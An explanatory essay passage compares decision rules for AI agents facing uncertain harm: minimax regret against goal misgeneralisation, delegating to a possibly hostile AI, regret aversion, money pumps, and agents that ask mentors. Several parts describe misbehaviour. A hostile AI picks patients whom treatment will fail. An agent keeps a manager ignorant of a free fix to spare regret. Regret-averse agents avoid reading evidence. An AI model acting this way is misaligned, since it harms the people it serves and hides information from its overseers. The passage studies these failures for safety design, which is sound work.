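AI researchers have used minimax regret mainly in training, where a simulator can supply the payoffs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies it to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal but pursues it skilfully. For example, a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and in most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. It then scores well in training, but still runs to the corner when the cheese is somewhere else.

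Standard training maximises the average reward over mazes drawn from a fixed distribution. Suppose total reward in a maze is between 0 and 1, a share α of the training mazes reveals the difference between the two goals, and training stops within ε of the best possible average. The paper's first theorem is that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can meet this standard if α is no greater than ε. Such a policy loses at most 1 in each revealing maze and nothing in the others, so its average is at most α below the best. If α is 1% and ε is 2%, for example, the mouse could ignore the cheese completely and still count as well trained.

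The second theorem is about any policy whose largest expected regret, over all distributions of mazes, is within ε of the minimum possible. Such a policy's expected reward is within ε of the best in every deployment, even one in which every maze reveals the difference. This is because the policy can see the maze it is in, so an ideal policy could act perfectly in each one and have no regret. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has an expected regret of at most ε in every deployment.

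The server agent can't see what the old program does, and an agent that can't tell which situation it is in may have regret whatever it chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases, but the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no single policy can avoid. In the example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, that amount is 9 if the agent can randomize its choice and 10 if it can't. Training can therefore teach an agent to tell situations apart only when the agent can observe evidence that distinguishes them.

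The researchers built three environments to test the idea. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, so the mouse may learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

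The regret-based methods use an adversary, a program that estimates the mouse's regret in different mazes and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. A simple adversary replays mazes it has already sampled, while a more advanced one, ACCEL, also edits them to make similar mazes. The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

Standard training produced mice with the wrong goal until the share of revealing mazes reached about 10% in the corner and key environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods worked when the share was 1%. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible reward in each maze exactly, it was robust in all three environments at every share tested above zero. In the dish environment, standard training was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the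 regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The exact calculation is possible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. A more realistic adversary estimates the best possible reward from the highest one that any mouse has earned in that maze so far. In the key environment, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than standard training. The mice rarely opened many chests in the revealing mazes by chance, so the adversary underestimated the best possible reward and therefore how far short of it the mice fell.

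Maximin did far worse. An adversary that selects for the lowest reward tends to choose mazes where walls block the way to the cheese. For most training mixtures in the corner environment, about 80% of the mazes it kept were impossible, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The mice learned so little that they failed even when the cheese was in its usual place. An impossible maze has no regret, because no policy could do better there, so keeping it does not help an adversary that maximizes regret.

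The second theorem covers only deployments whose mazes all come from the set the designer specified. The researchers also assume that the agent can train in the revealing mazes once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct there. When the training distribution had no revealing mazes, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. The designer had to provide for cheese outside the corner, but didn't have to know that the corner was a misleading goal.

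### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

Sometimes the uncertainty is about the AI itself. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a designer who lets an AI choose which patients get a treatment, without knowing whether the AI wants to help or harm them. Treating a patient counts as 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated counts as 0. The designer can fix the share of patients that the AI treats and limit how much the AI's information reveals about who would benefit.

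The two economists' designer scores each arrangement by a weighted average of its best-case and worst-case payoffs, not by regret. This rule is named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In the best case, the AI is helpful and the facts are favourable. In the worst case, the AI is hostile and the facts are as bad as the designer's limits allow. The designer has to choose the weight, which expresses how cautious to be.

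The first three rows of the table come from their main example, in which the treatment works for 4/9 of patients and the worst case has a weight of 5/8. The last row and the shortfalls show what minimax regret would recommend if the designer considered only the best and worst cases. Each shortfall is the gap between an arrangement's result and the best result available in the same case, which is 4/9 if the AI is helpful and 0 if it is hostile.

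| Arrangement | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted average | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited information | 4/9 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| No patient's known chance of success below 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| No patient's known chance of success below 2/9 | 2/7 | 0.29 | −0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

With unlimited information, a hostile AI can choose to treat only patients whom the treatment will fail. If the AI can't identify any patients with less than a one-in-three chance of success, at least a third of those it treats will benefit, even if it is hostile. The designer still lets the AI have the information that identifies patients who are sure to benefit, because a helpful AI needs it. This arrangement is the best possible when the worst case has a weight of 5/8.

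Minimax regret would give the AI somewhat more freedom, because it counts the benefit lost by restricting a helpful AI on the same scale as the harm done by a hostile one. It gives the same result as the weighted rule with about 46% of the weight on the worst case. The payoffs determine that figure, so the designer doesn't have to pick it, but also can't raise it within the rule if it seems too low.

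Fudenberg and Liang also find that limiting only the number of patients treated is a poor safeguard. If the AI's information is unlimited, each unit of best-case benefit comes with one unit of worst-case harm, whatever the limit on patients. Restricting the information improves this tradeoff. The designer should also delegate first in groups where the treatment works for about half the patients, because there the AI's choices add the most benefit for a given risk. But in the model, the harm from any one decision is at most 1, while the harm from an agent that can erase a company's records has no such cap unless somebody restricts what the agent can do.

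## Is it rational for an artificial agent to avoid regret?

A designer can make a machine take regret into account without giving it feelings, because minimax regret and the regret function Q are only arithmetic. There are three main arguments for doing so. The first is that regret is painful, so avoiding it spares somebody that pain. The second is that avoiding regret expresses a concern for doing what is in fact best, which expected utility may leave out. The third is that it may keep tiny chances of enormous gains or losses from dominating decisions.

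### Whose regret counts?

Bell's argument rests on the pain of regret, so it gives an agent without feelings no reason to avoid regret on its own account. But the people the agent works for do feel regret. Suppose the server agent restarts the machine for $2,000, and the manager later reads that the free change of setting would have been harmless. If the manager would pay $300 to avoid that regret, a designer can add $300 to the cost of restarting in the states where the manager would feel it, and the agent can maximise expected utility as before.

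People can only regret what they find out about. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) includes this in its model, where regret depends on the gap between what a person got and what they believe the best alternative would have brought, after they have learned everything they are going to learn. In one example, Bob has to accept or reject a job offer without knowing whether he could get a better one elsewhere. If he cares enough about regret, he rejects the offer when he is going to find out and accepts it when he isn't.

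An agent that tries to spare its users regret could therefore succeed by keeping them ignorant. The server agent, for example, could meet that goal by never telling the manager that a free fix existed. A designer could forbid this, or could count the missed saving whether or not the manager hears of it, but then the calculation would no longer depend on the manager's feelings.

Regret also concerns a person's own choices. Battigalli and colleagues describe a football captain who can take a penalty or leave it to an equally good teammate. Each of them scores half the time. If the captain shoots and misses, a shot to the other side would have gone in, so the regret is a whole goal. If the teammate misses, the captain would have had only an even chance of scoring, so the regret is half a goal. A captain who feels any regret therefore prefers to delegate, and might do so even if the teammate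 were worse. If one goal's worth of regret hurts as much as losing a goal, the captain would delegate to a teammate who scores only slightly more than one time in three.

Someone who hands a job to an AI agent likewise escapes some of the regret about how the job is done, and people who had no say escape all of it. In another of the paper's examples, a voter who will die before the effects of climate policy are clear cannot regret the vote, and neither can the voter's children, because they didn't cast it. Customers who lose data because of an agent's decision may be furious, but they can't regret a decision they didn't make. Users' regret can count slightly against an option, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an action does.

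### Doing what is in fact best

Wilkinson (2024), in *Regret Aversion*, offers a motivation for avoiding regret that doesn't depend on feelings. Someone might want the option they choose to turn out better, or perhaps a lot better, than the alternatives would have. According to Wilkinson, this desire can reflect a partial concern for doing what is objectively best, which is especially compelling in moral decisions.

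Suppose there are ten equally likely states. Option A is better than option B by 1 in nine of them, and B is better than A by 10 in the last. Expected utility favours B, by 10 to 9. But A turns out to be the better choice nine times out of ten, which seems to count in its favour, and could do so for a machine as much as for a person.

Loomes and Sugden's followers mean something slightly different by regret aversion. They use a convex Q, which exaggerates large differences, so the cubed rule favours B by 1,000 to 9. A chooser who mainly wants to come out ahead needs a Q that flattens as differences grow. On the simplest reading of Wilkinson's idea, the two kinds of regret aversion have opposite effects, so an argument for one doesn't support the other.

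An agent that cared only about coming out ahead would make the absurd choice of an action that saves a dollar in 60% of states and destroys the company's records in the other 40%. This concern is plausible only in a partial form, where a larger difference still counts for more, but less than in proportion to its size. Even then, the expected losses add up when an agent makes the same kind of choice many times. Over 1,000 choices like the one between A and B, an agent that always picks A can expect to end up 100 behind one that always picks B, and its owner might reasonably ask what they got in return. The case for this concern is stronger in a single, unrepeatable moral decision than in the daily work of most agents.

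### Tiny chances of huge stakes

An expected-utility agent gives up a sure gain of 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize worth more than a billion. Accounting for regret makes the agent even more willing to take such gambles if Q is convex. Under the cubed rule, the prize only has to be worth slightly more than a thousand.

A Q that levels off for large differences does better. Suppose an agent counts any difference above $1 million as $1 million. The one-in-a-billion chance of a $10 trillion failure then adds at most a tenth of a cent to the case for restarting the server, and the agent can ignore it. Like an agent with bounded utility, this one won't pay extra to avoid the larger of two disasters. But it escapes one of the problems Wilkinson had earlier found in attempts to avoid fanaticism, where choices come to depend on remote events such as the quality of life in ancient Egypt.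 Those events add the same amount to both options, so they cancel out in a rule that uses only differences.

This protection is incomplete, however. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that real decisions are seldom between a sure thing and a tiny chance. A voter's candidate, for example, usually has a middling chance of winning, which the vote raises very slightly. An example adapted from Tarsney's shows how a capped Q can fail in such a case. State 2 is more likely than state 1, but only by two in a billion.

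| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1,001 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1,000 |

X offers practically the same chance of 1,000 as Y, plus 1 for certain, so expected utility favours X. If Q counts every difference above 100 as 100, the extra 1 has no effect. X is then ahead by 100 in state 1 and behind by 100 in state 2, and the agent picks Y because state 2 is very slightly more likely. It gives up a sure gain of 1 for an extra two-in-a-billion chance of 1,000, which is the kind of choice the cap was supposed to prevent.

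Tarsney proves that if a rule avoids fanaticism in all such cases, by always preferring a modest sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, its preferences must be cyclic. The proof assumes that for any outcome there is a better one, and that getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain. A small example with three equally likely states shows how a cycle can arise when an agent compares two options only by which is more likely to turn out better.

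| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds 1 in two states and subtracts 3 in the other, so the agent accepts it. After three trades, the agent has 3 whatever happens, when it could have kept 4. The actual proof uses the same pattern with so many states that each is very improbable. Tarsney admits that this makes the preferences hard to exploit, since an agent that ignores differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ might need a thousand trillion trades to complete the circle. Even so, Tarsney considers circular preferences a very serious drawback, and suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should instead leave some pairs of options unranked.

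### Going round in circles

With a convex Q, three trades are enough. Divide the payoffs in the example of the three-sided die by ten, so that A pays 1, 2 and 3 and B pays 2, 3 and 1, and add an option C that pays 3, 1 and 2. Under the cubed rule,

A against B: ⅓ × [(1 − 2)³ + (2 − 3)³ + (3 − 1)³] = ⅓ × (−1 − 1 + 8) = 2,

so A beats B. The calculation for B against C has the same numbers in a different order, and so has the one for C against A. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

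A trader who knows this can make money from it. The agent starts with A and pays 0.3 to swap it for C, then 0.3 to swap C for B, then 0.3 to swap B for A. It accepts every offer because it would pay up to about 0.33 for each swap. It ends up with A again, but has paid 0.9. After three such cycles it has paid 2.7, which is more than the gamble's average prize of 2.

Loomes and Sugden argue that having A after rejecting B differs from having A after rejecting C, because the person has different things to regret. Liking one and disliking the other is therefore not inconsistent. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan also note that violating transitivity isn't necessarily a drawback. This defence is fair for people, but an agent that feels nothing has the same A whichever option it rejected, so it gets nothing in return for the fees it paid the trader.

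Another way out is to choose Q so that the circles never arise. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that exactly one family of regret functions is transitive when the options are independent, meaning that separate draws settle them. It has the form

Q(x) = b(aˣ − a⁻ˣ),

with b positive and a greater than 1. The reason is that a raised to a difference splits into two factors, one for each option. The comparison then comes down to giving each option a score of its own,

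score = E[aᵘ] / E[a⁻ᵘ],

where u is the option's utility and E stands for the average over its possible outcomes. Scores are numbers, and numbers can't go round in a circle.

This rule still captures some of what made regret theory attractive. Let a be e, about 2.718, and let utility be money in thousands. The sure 3,000 then scores about 403 and the 0.8 chance of 4,000 about 204, so the agent takes the sure money. With Kahneman and Tversky's smaller probabilities, the 4,000 gamble scores 14.6 and the 3,000 gamble 7.6, so the agent switches, as most people did.

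But the designer has to be careful with units. If the designer measures utility as money in tens of thousands and keeps a the same, the sure 3,000 scores 1.82 and the 0.8 chance of 4,000 scores 1.89, so the agent gambles. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan note that a change of scale requires a matching change in Q. Expected utility needs no such adjustment.

A more serious limitation is that transitivity fails when the same states determine the outcomes of both options. This is true of A, B and C, and the exponential rule produces the same preference cycle among them as the cube. An agent's options normally share states because the agent acts in one world. For example, whether the old program breaks something affects every plan that involves the setting.

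### Can an agent see the pump coming?

An agent that plans ahead would foresee where the trades lead. Suppose it knows that the trader will offer C, then B, then A, for 0.3 each, and will leave after any refusal. If the agent ever held B, it would pay to get A back. So when it holds C, accepting B would leave it with A after three fees, and it prefers to keep C after paying only one. It therefore makes the first swap and refuses the second. It has not been cheated, because it paid 0.3 for an option it prefers to A.

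A different sequence of choices can make even an agent that plans ahead pay unnecessarily. The agent owns A and can pay 0.3 to keep it for good, or go on. If it goes on, it can take B or go on again. If it goes on again, it can have either C or A for free. At the last step, it would take C, because it prefers C to A. One step earlier, it would therefore expect to end up with either B or C, and would take B. So at the start it compares B with A less the fee, and it pays because it still prefers A after paying 0.3. Looking ahead has led the agent to pay for A, which it could have kept for free by going on twice and then choosing A.

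Tarsney, citing Gustafsson, considers the money-pump argument against circular preferences particularly strong. But to exploit the agent, somebody has to know its Q and offer the right choices in the right order, and a simple rule such as "never buy back what you have sold" would block the simplest version. Bales may well be right that the threat of exploitation doesn't show that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Still, a designer who can choose the agent's decision rule has little reason to pick one known to be exploitable, especially if the agent will deal with strangers.

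The best reply is to compare all the plans at once. Battigalli and colleagues describe a version of regret theory by Quiggin (1994) in which an option's regret in each state is how far it falls short of the best option there, as in minimax regret, and the chooser averages that regret over the states. A, B and C then each fall short by 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so they tie, and the agent won't pay to swap. It also won't pay the fee to keep A if it judges whole plans at the outset and sticks to the one it chose, because going on twice and then taking A is better in every state. This removes the circular preferences, but each option's value now depends on which other options are being compared.

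### An option nobody wants

Minimax regret gives the simplest example of how adding an option can change an agent's choice between two others. Suppose there are two possible states and two options, F and G. The agent chooses F because its largest shortfall from the best available option is 5, while G's is 6. If a third option, H, becomes available and raises F's largest shortfall above G's, the agent switches to G.

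| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest shortfall without H | Largest shortfall with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| G | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| H | 0 | 12 | | 10 |

Adding H reverses the agent's choice between F and G, even though the agent doesn't choose H and learns nothing new from it about how F and G would turn out. This is like a diner switching from steak to fish on hearing that there is also soup.

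A defender can say that H matters because it raises the best available payoff in state 2 from 5 to 12. Getting nothing in that state is then a bigger failure, and someone who wants to stay close to the best possible result should care about that. It also helps the defense that adding an option changes no existing shortfall if another option is at least as good in every state, because the added option can't raise the best payoff in any state.

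An option can be terrible without being hopeless in this sense, though. If H paid −1,000 in state 1 instead of 0, the shortfalls of F and G would be the same as in the table, and the agent would still switch to G. A supplier who wanted to sell G could cause this switch by adding one product like H to the catalogue.

The problem is worse for an agent that thinks up its own options. A program that can write code chooses from the plans it has found so far. If it searches for another minute and finds a gamble that would do very well in one unlikely state, its choice between two sensible repairs may change, although it has learned nothing new about either. Halpern and Leung mention that options could be given different weights, which would let a designer discount such gambles. But someone would then have to decide how much weight to give each option the agent isn't going to choose.

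### Changing plans halfway

Menus also shrink over time, because each step rules out some plans. Halpern and Leung use this to explain procrastination. Suppose a student has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be easy or hard. In one set of numbers that satisfies their conditions, each day of play adds 4 to the student's utility, studying on both days adds 11 if the exam is hard, and not studying at all subtracts 6 if it is hard.

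| Plan | Payoff if easy | Payoff if hard | Largest shortfall on day 1 | Largest shortfall on day 2, remaining plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 11 | 8 | |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Play both days | 8 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

On the first day, the student plans to play and then study. On the second day, studying from the start is no longer possible. If she stops counting it as an option, the best payoff she could get in the hard case falls from 11 to 4, so not studying would cause her less regret. She then plays again, although she has learned nothing new.

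If she keeps the lost plan on the menu, the shortfalls on the second day are still 7 for studying and 9 for playing, so she sticks to her plan. Halpern and Leung prove that this always works for an agent that learns nothing along the way. Many decision theorists would object that it's irrational to care about options that are gone. Two agents with the same beliefs and the same choices ahead of them could act differently just because of what each turned down earlier. In practice, an agent that takes over a half-finished job from another program would also need a list of everything the other program could have done and didn't.

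When the agent does learn something, keeping the whole menu of options isn't always enough. Suppose a repair has a 60% chance of working and is worth 10 if it works and nothing if it fails. A safe alternative is worth 5.5. The expected shortfall is 0.4 × 5.5 = 2.2 for the repair and 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7 for the alternative, so the agent plans to do the repair.

Before starting the repair, the agent reads a report. The result is "match" if the repair will work and a hidden flag is on, or if the repair will fail and the flag is off. Otherwise it is "no match". The flag has nothing to do with the repair, and nobody has any idea how likely it is to be on. If the flag is almost certainly on, "match" means that the repair will almost certainly work, and if it is almost certainly off, "match" means that the repair will almost certainly fail. After reading "match", an agent that considers every probability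 for the flag, and updates each one separately, thinks that the repair's chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1. Its largest expected shortfalls are now 5.5 for the repair and 4.5 for the alternative, so it switches to the alternative. It would also have switched after "no match", so it knew before reading the report that it would abandon its plan.

Halpern and Leung's method also reweights the probabilities by how well each predicted the report, which keeps the agent to its plan in this example. They find that, in general, an agent of this kind avoids such reversals only if its set of beliefs meets a further condition. Related rules require similar conditions, which often fail in practice. An expected-utility agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way never makes these reversals.

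Planning ahead is again a partial remedy. A student who knows that she won't follow through on a plan to study tomorrow can rule it out and choose between studying on both days and playing on both. In the table, the largest shortfalls of these two options are 8 and 9, so she starts studying at once. But if doing very well on a hard exam were worth 9 instead of 11, the largest shortfalls would be 8 and 7, and she would knowingly play on both days. *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Krähmer and Stone, 2005) treats such situations as a game between a person's successive selves. This makes the behaviour predictable, but an agent that has to plan around its own future decisions isn't obviously better than one that doesn't.

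Regret by itself doesn't force anyone to change plans. The players in Battigalli and colleagues' model have consistent preferences over time. They judge the final result against every strategy they had at the start, including those no longer available, and they assign each event a single probability.

### Preferring not to know

In one of the paper's examples, a player can bet or not. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing one costs 1. The chance of winning is either 60% or 30%, with equal probability, and the player can find out which for free before deciding. This information is useful because without it the chance of winning is 45%, and the player does best not to bet. A player who has it can bet only when the chance is 60%, for an average profit of 0.1.

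Suppose that each unit of regret costs this player 0.8. If the player looks and the chance turns out to be 60%, betting is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1 − 0.8) = −0.12,

because a lost bet hurts twice, once as a loss and once as a mistake. Not betting would be worse still, at −0.16, since the player would know that they had passed up a good bet. When the chance is 30%, the player doesn't bet and has nothing to regret. Looking is therefore worth −0.06 on average. A player who neither looks nor bets gets exactly 0, and so turns down free and valuable information.

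Battigalli and colleagues prove that when regret is proportional to how much more a player could have earned, and two strategies earn the same on average, the player never prefers the one that reveals more afterwards. Given two equally good repairs, an agent built this way would tend to choose the one that leaves less evidence of what the other might have done. Anyone who controls what such an agent learns afterwards can therefore influence its choices. For example, in a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the amount they bid. If regretful bidders' beliefs about their rivals stay the same, they bid at least as much when the losing bids are hidden as when they are revealed, because the winner cannot see how much they overpaid.

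The same motive may explain why people dislike unknown odds. In *Anticipated regret as an explanation of uncertainty aversion* (Krähmer and Stone, 2013), the chooser compares an option's result with what the best option in hindsight would have produced. Choosing an option with unknown odds carries a particular risk, because the result reveals something about those odds and can change which option looks best in hindsight. For example, if someone bets on red and draws a black ball from an urn of unknown mixture, the draw is evidence that the urn holds mostly black balls, so the bet begins to look like a mistake. If the urn is known to be half red, a black ball reveals nothing new about the mixture, and the loss is only bad luck.

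Regret aversion is an attractive explanation of human behaviour but a bad design for an agent. People might want the server agent to avoid changing a setting that an old, unfamiliar program reads, because customers could lose data. If the agent instead avoided the change because it might discover that it had chosen badly, it would have the same reason not to read the program's code, which is the only step that could show whether the change is safe.

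A defender can answer that an agent should count its shortfall in the true state of the world even if it never learns what that state was, so staying ignorant would not reduce its regret. Minimax regret already does this, which is why the robot on the stairs opened its container to check the cupcakes. This reply answers the betting example, but an agent that foresaw how the "match" report would upset its plan would still have a reason not to read it.

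Another possible remedy is to give the agent the same feedback whatever it does. Battigalli and colleagues prove that, if regret is proportional to the shortfall, such an agent chooses exactly as if it maximised expected money. This simple form of regret therefore affects the agent's decisions only when feedback depends on what it chooses, and then it gives the agent a motive to avoid information.

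## Rules for an AI agent facing harm it cannot quantify, compared on one case

A designer can leave out the kind of regret that gives an agent a reason to avoid information. Several other rules remain, and applying them all to the same case makes them easier to compare.

Suppose an agent finds a fault in a company's billing system. It can stop and report the fault, or repair it itself. Reporting has a value of −10 because the bills go out late. The repair goes normally with probability 0.9, which has a value of −2. With probability 0.1, it has an effect that nobody can describe, whose value is m. The company knows only that this effect won't be a benefit and won't be worse than some limit −L, so m lies between −L and 0.

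The repair is worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1m = −1.8 + 0.1m, and stopping is worth −10. The two are equal when m is −82. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore needs an estimate of m, and it repairs the fault if that estimate is above −82.

A maximin agent assumes that m is −L, so it stops if L exceeds 82. (This agent accepts the 10% chance as a fact. One that ignored the probability and compared only the worst outcomes would stop once L exceeded 10.)

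Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. If it stops and the effect would have been harmless, it falls short by 8.2. If it repairs and m is −L, it falls short by 0.1L − 8.2. The agent therefore stops if L exceeds 164, as would an expected-utility agent that put m at the midpoint of the range. If the agent may randomise and L is above 82, it repairs with probability 82/L.

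In Liu's model, with v(x) = 1 − x, the repair's known result counts as −1.8 instead of −2, and its unknown effect counts as zero. The repair beats stopping by 8.2 in one state and by 10 in the other, so the agent makes the repair whatever L is. If the designer moves the zero point to an outcome of −1,000, stopping is worth 990, the repair's known result is worth 0.9 × 998 = 898.2, and its unknown effect is worth 0. Stopping is then better in both states, so the agent stops whatever L is. With a linear Q, the agent switches from repairing to stopping when the zero point falls to about −44.

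| Rule | L = 50 | L = 100 | L = 200 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, m estimated at −30 | Repair | Repair | Repair | Repair |
| Expected utility, m estimated at −L/2 | Repair | Repair | Stop | Stop |
| Maximin | Repair | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Minimax regret | Repair | Repair | Stop | Stop |
| Minimax regret with randomising | Repair | Repair 82% of the time | Repair 41% of the time | Repair 8% of the time |
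| Liu's model, zero at no damage | Repair | Repair | Repair | Repair |
| Liu's model, zero at −1,000 | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Every rule except Liu's requires a figure for the harm, either an estimate or a limit. Liu's model works without one only because the size of the harm doesn't affect its result.

### Paying for an answer

Now suppose the agent can, as a third option, pay an engineer a fee c to work out m, which is how bad the effect would be if it occurred. The engineer can't say whether it will occur. Once the agent knows m, it picks the better of repairing and stopping, so its shortfall is exactly c in every state.

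A minimax-regret agent that doesn't randomise therefore asks whenever c is below both 8.2 and 0.1L − 8.2. Compared with stopping, the repair could save at most 8.2 and lose at most 0.1L − 8.2. Similarly, in the off-switch game, the gain from waiting for a human was the smaller of an expected benefit and an expected harm.

Once L passes 164, only the 8.2 matters. The agent should pay up to 8.2 whether the worst effect is −200 or −200 million. It needs to know that the harm could be large but not how large, and it can calculate the 8.2 from costs the company already knows. This makes asking the most useful answer that any of the rules gives to the problem. (If the agent may randomise, the most it should pay is a little lower, at 8.2 − 672/L, or about 7.5 when L is 1,000.)

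A maximin agent never pays for an answer, because the worst answer would lead it to stop at a total cost of 10 + c, while stopping without asking costs only 10. How much an expected-utility agent would pay depends on its prior. An agent that considers every value of m between −1,000 and 0 equally likely would pay at most 0.34, because it already plans to stop and the answer would change that plan only 8.2% of the time. An agent that gives the effect a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of being −1,000 plans to repair, and would pay up to 4.59.

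The minimax regret result assumes that the engineer is reliable. Suppose the engineer mistakes a harmful effect for a harmless one, or the reverse, 5% of the time. When L is above 164, the largest shortfall from following the advice is then c + 0.05 × (0.1L − 8.2), which grows with L. If L is above about 1,720, this exceeds 8.2 even when c is zero, and the agent should stop regardless of what the engineer says. Asking removes the need to quantify the harm only if the person who answers is unlikely to miss it.

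### Inverse reward design

Researchers have built the same ideas into learning agents. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that works out which values its designer never gave it. The designer, Alice, wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for those terrains and forgets that the robot might meet lava. A robot that follows the function literally may drive into the lava, because the function gives lava an arbitrary value.

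Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence of what she wants. The robot assumes that she chose a function that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in training).

The expected reward is what a robot following the written function would earn in the training environment, and β represents how good a designer Alice is. The training maps contained no lava, so a true reward that punishes lava explains her function just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns much about grass and dirt but stays unsure about lava. It then samples several possible reward functions and looks for the route with the highest worst-case reward among them.

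The test maps were 5% lava. The robot usually avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain, and did about as well when it had only raw measurements. All the methods did much worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets, because the classifier could misclassify lava as a target.

The robot avoids unfamiliar things in general, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. Worst-case planning also depends on where zero is set, a less obvious problem described in their appendix. Suppose crossing one unit of a new surface is worth between −5 and 10, and the robot must cross either one unit or three. The worst cases are −5 and −15, so it crosses one. If the designer instead measures value relative to crossing three units, that option is worth 0 and crossing one unit is worth between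 −20 and 10, so the robot crosses three.

To fix this, the researchers chose a reference, such as the robot's starting position, and gave it the same value under every possible reward function. Of the three references they tried, the average behaviour in training worked best, but they expected the right choice to depend on the situation. In the repair case, with stopping as the reference, an agent using this method would stop if any of its sampled values for m were below −82. It would have no reason to pay for an answer, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to become important.

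### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, added someone the agent can ask. Their theoretical agent assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which predict the results of its actions. It selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a threshold β, say 95%, and plans as if the worst of them were true. A higher β includes less likely models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

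At each step, the agent may let a mentor choose the action. To decide, it samples a world-model and a guess about how the mentor behaves, then calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if that result beats its own pessimistic plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan of its own has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible reward.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, there is a model that matches the real world until E occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, observations fit this model as well as they fit the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent plans for, and the agent won't cause E. With high probability, then, E either never happens or is first caused by an action the mentor chose. This holds even if the designer never thought of E.

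The probability that this protection holds throughout the agent's life is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the initial probability of the model with the disaster, divided by w. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999999. An agent that pessimistic has to plan for some very strange possibilities. Cohen and Hutter note that w could in practice be much higher if the mentor made many of the early decisions.

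They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring approaches zero, but these results don't show how long either takes. The true world has to be among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable unless the collection of models is very simple. The guarantee also protects against all new events, including good ones, but not against a disaster that has happened before. In the repair case, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the first use of an untried repair to the engineer.

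### Learning when to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use world-models. Its agent's payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. Because small risks compound in a product but not in an average, an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without an irreparable mistake.

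The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but the designer wants it to ask less often as it learns. The first result is that, in general, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The second result is that the rate of asking and the risk the agent adds to the mentor's own can both approach zero under two conditions. The mentor's way of acting must be simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes do no lasting harm, and what the mentor does in one situation must work almost as well in similar ones.

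An agent that satisfies these conditions can act alone in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones. It can do this without a probability or a value for the harm, and without ever observing how close it came to disaster.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. In its example, an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. No agent can tell which is which without help. When the paper's agent can ask a mentor, its regret, measured against the mentor's performance, grows more slowly than the number of steps, and so does the number of questions it asks.

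The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps when n = 1 and about four million times as many steps when n = 10. A description of a company's servers would need far more than ten numbers. The bound covers the worst case, so an actual agent might learn much faster.

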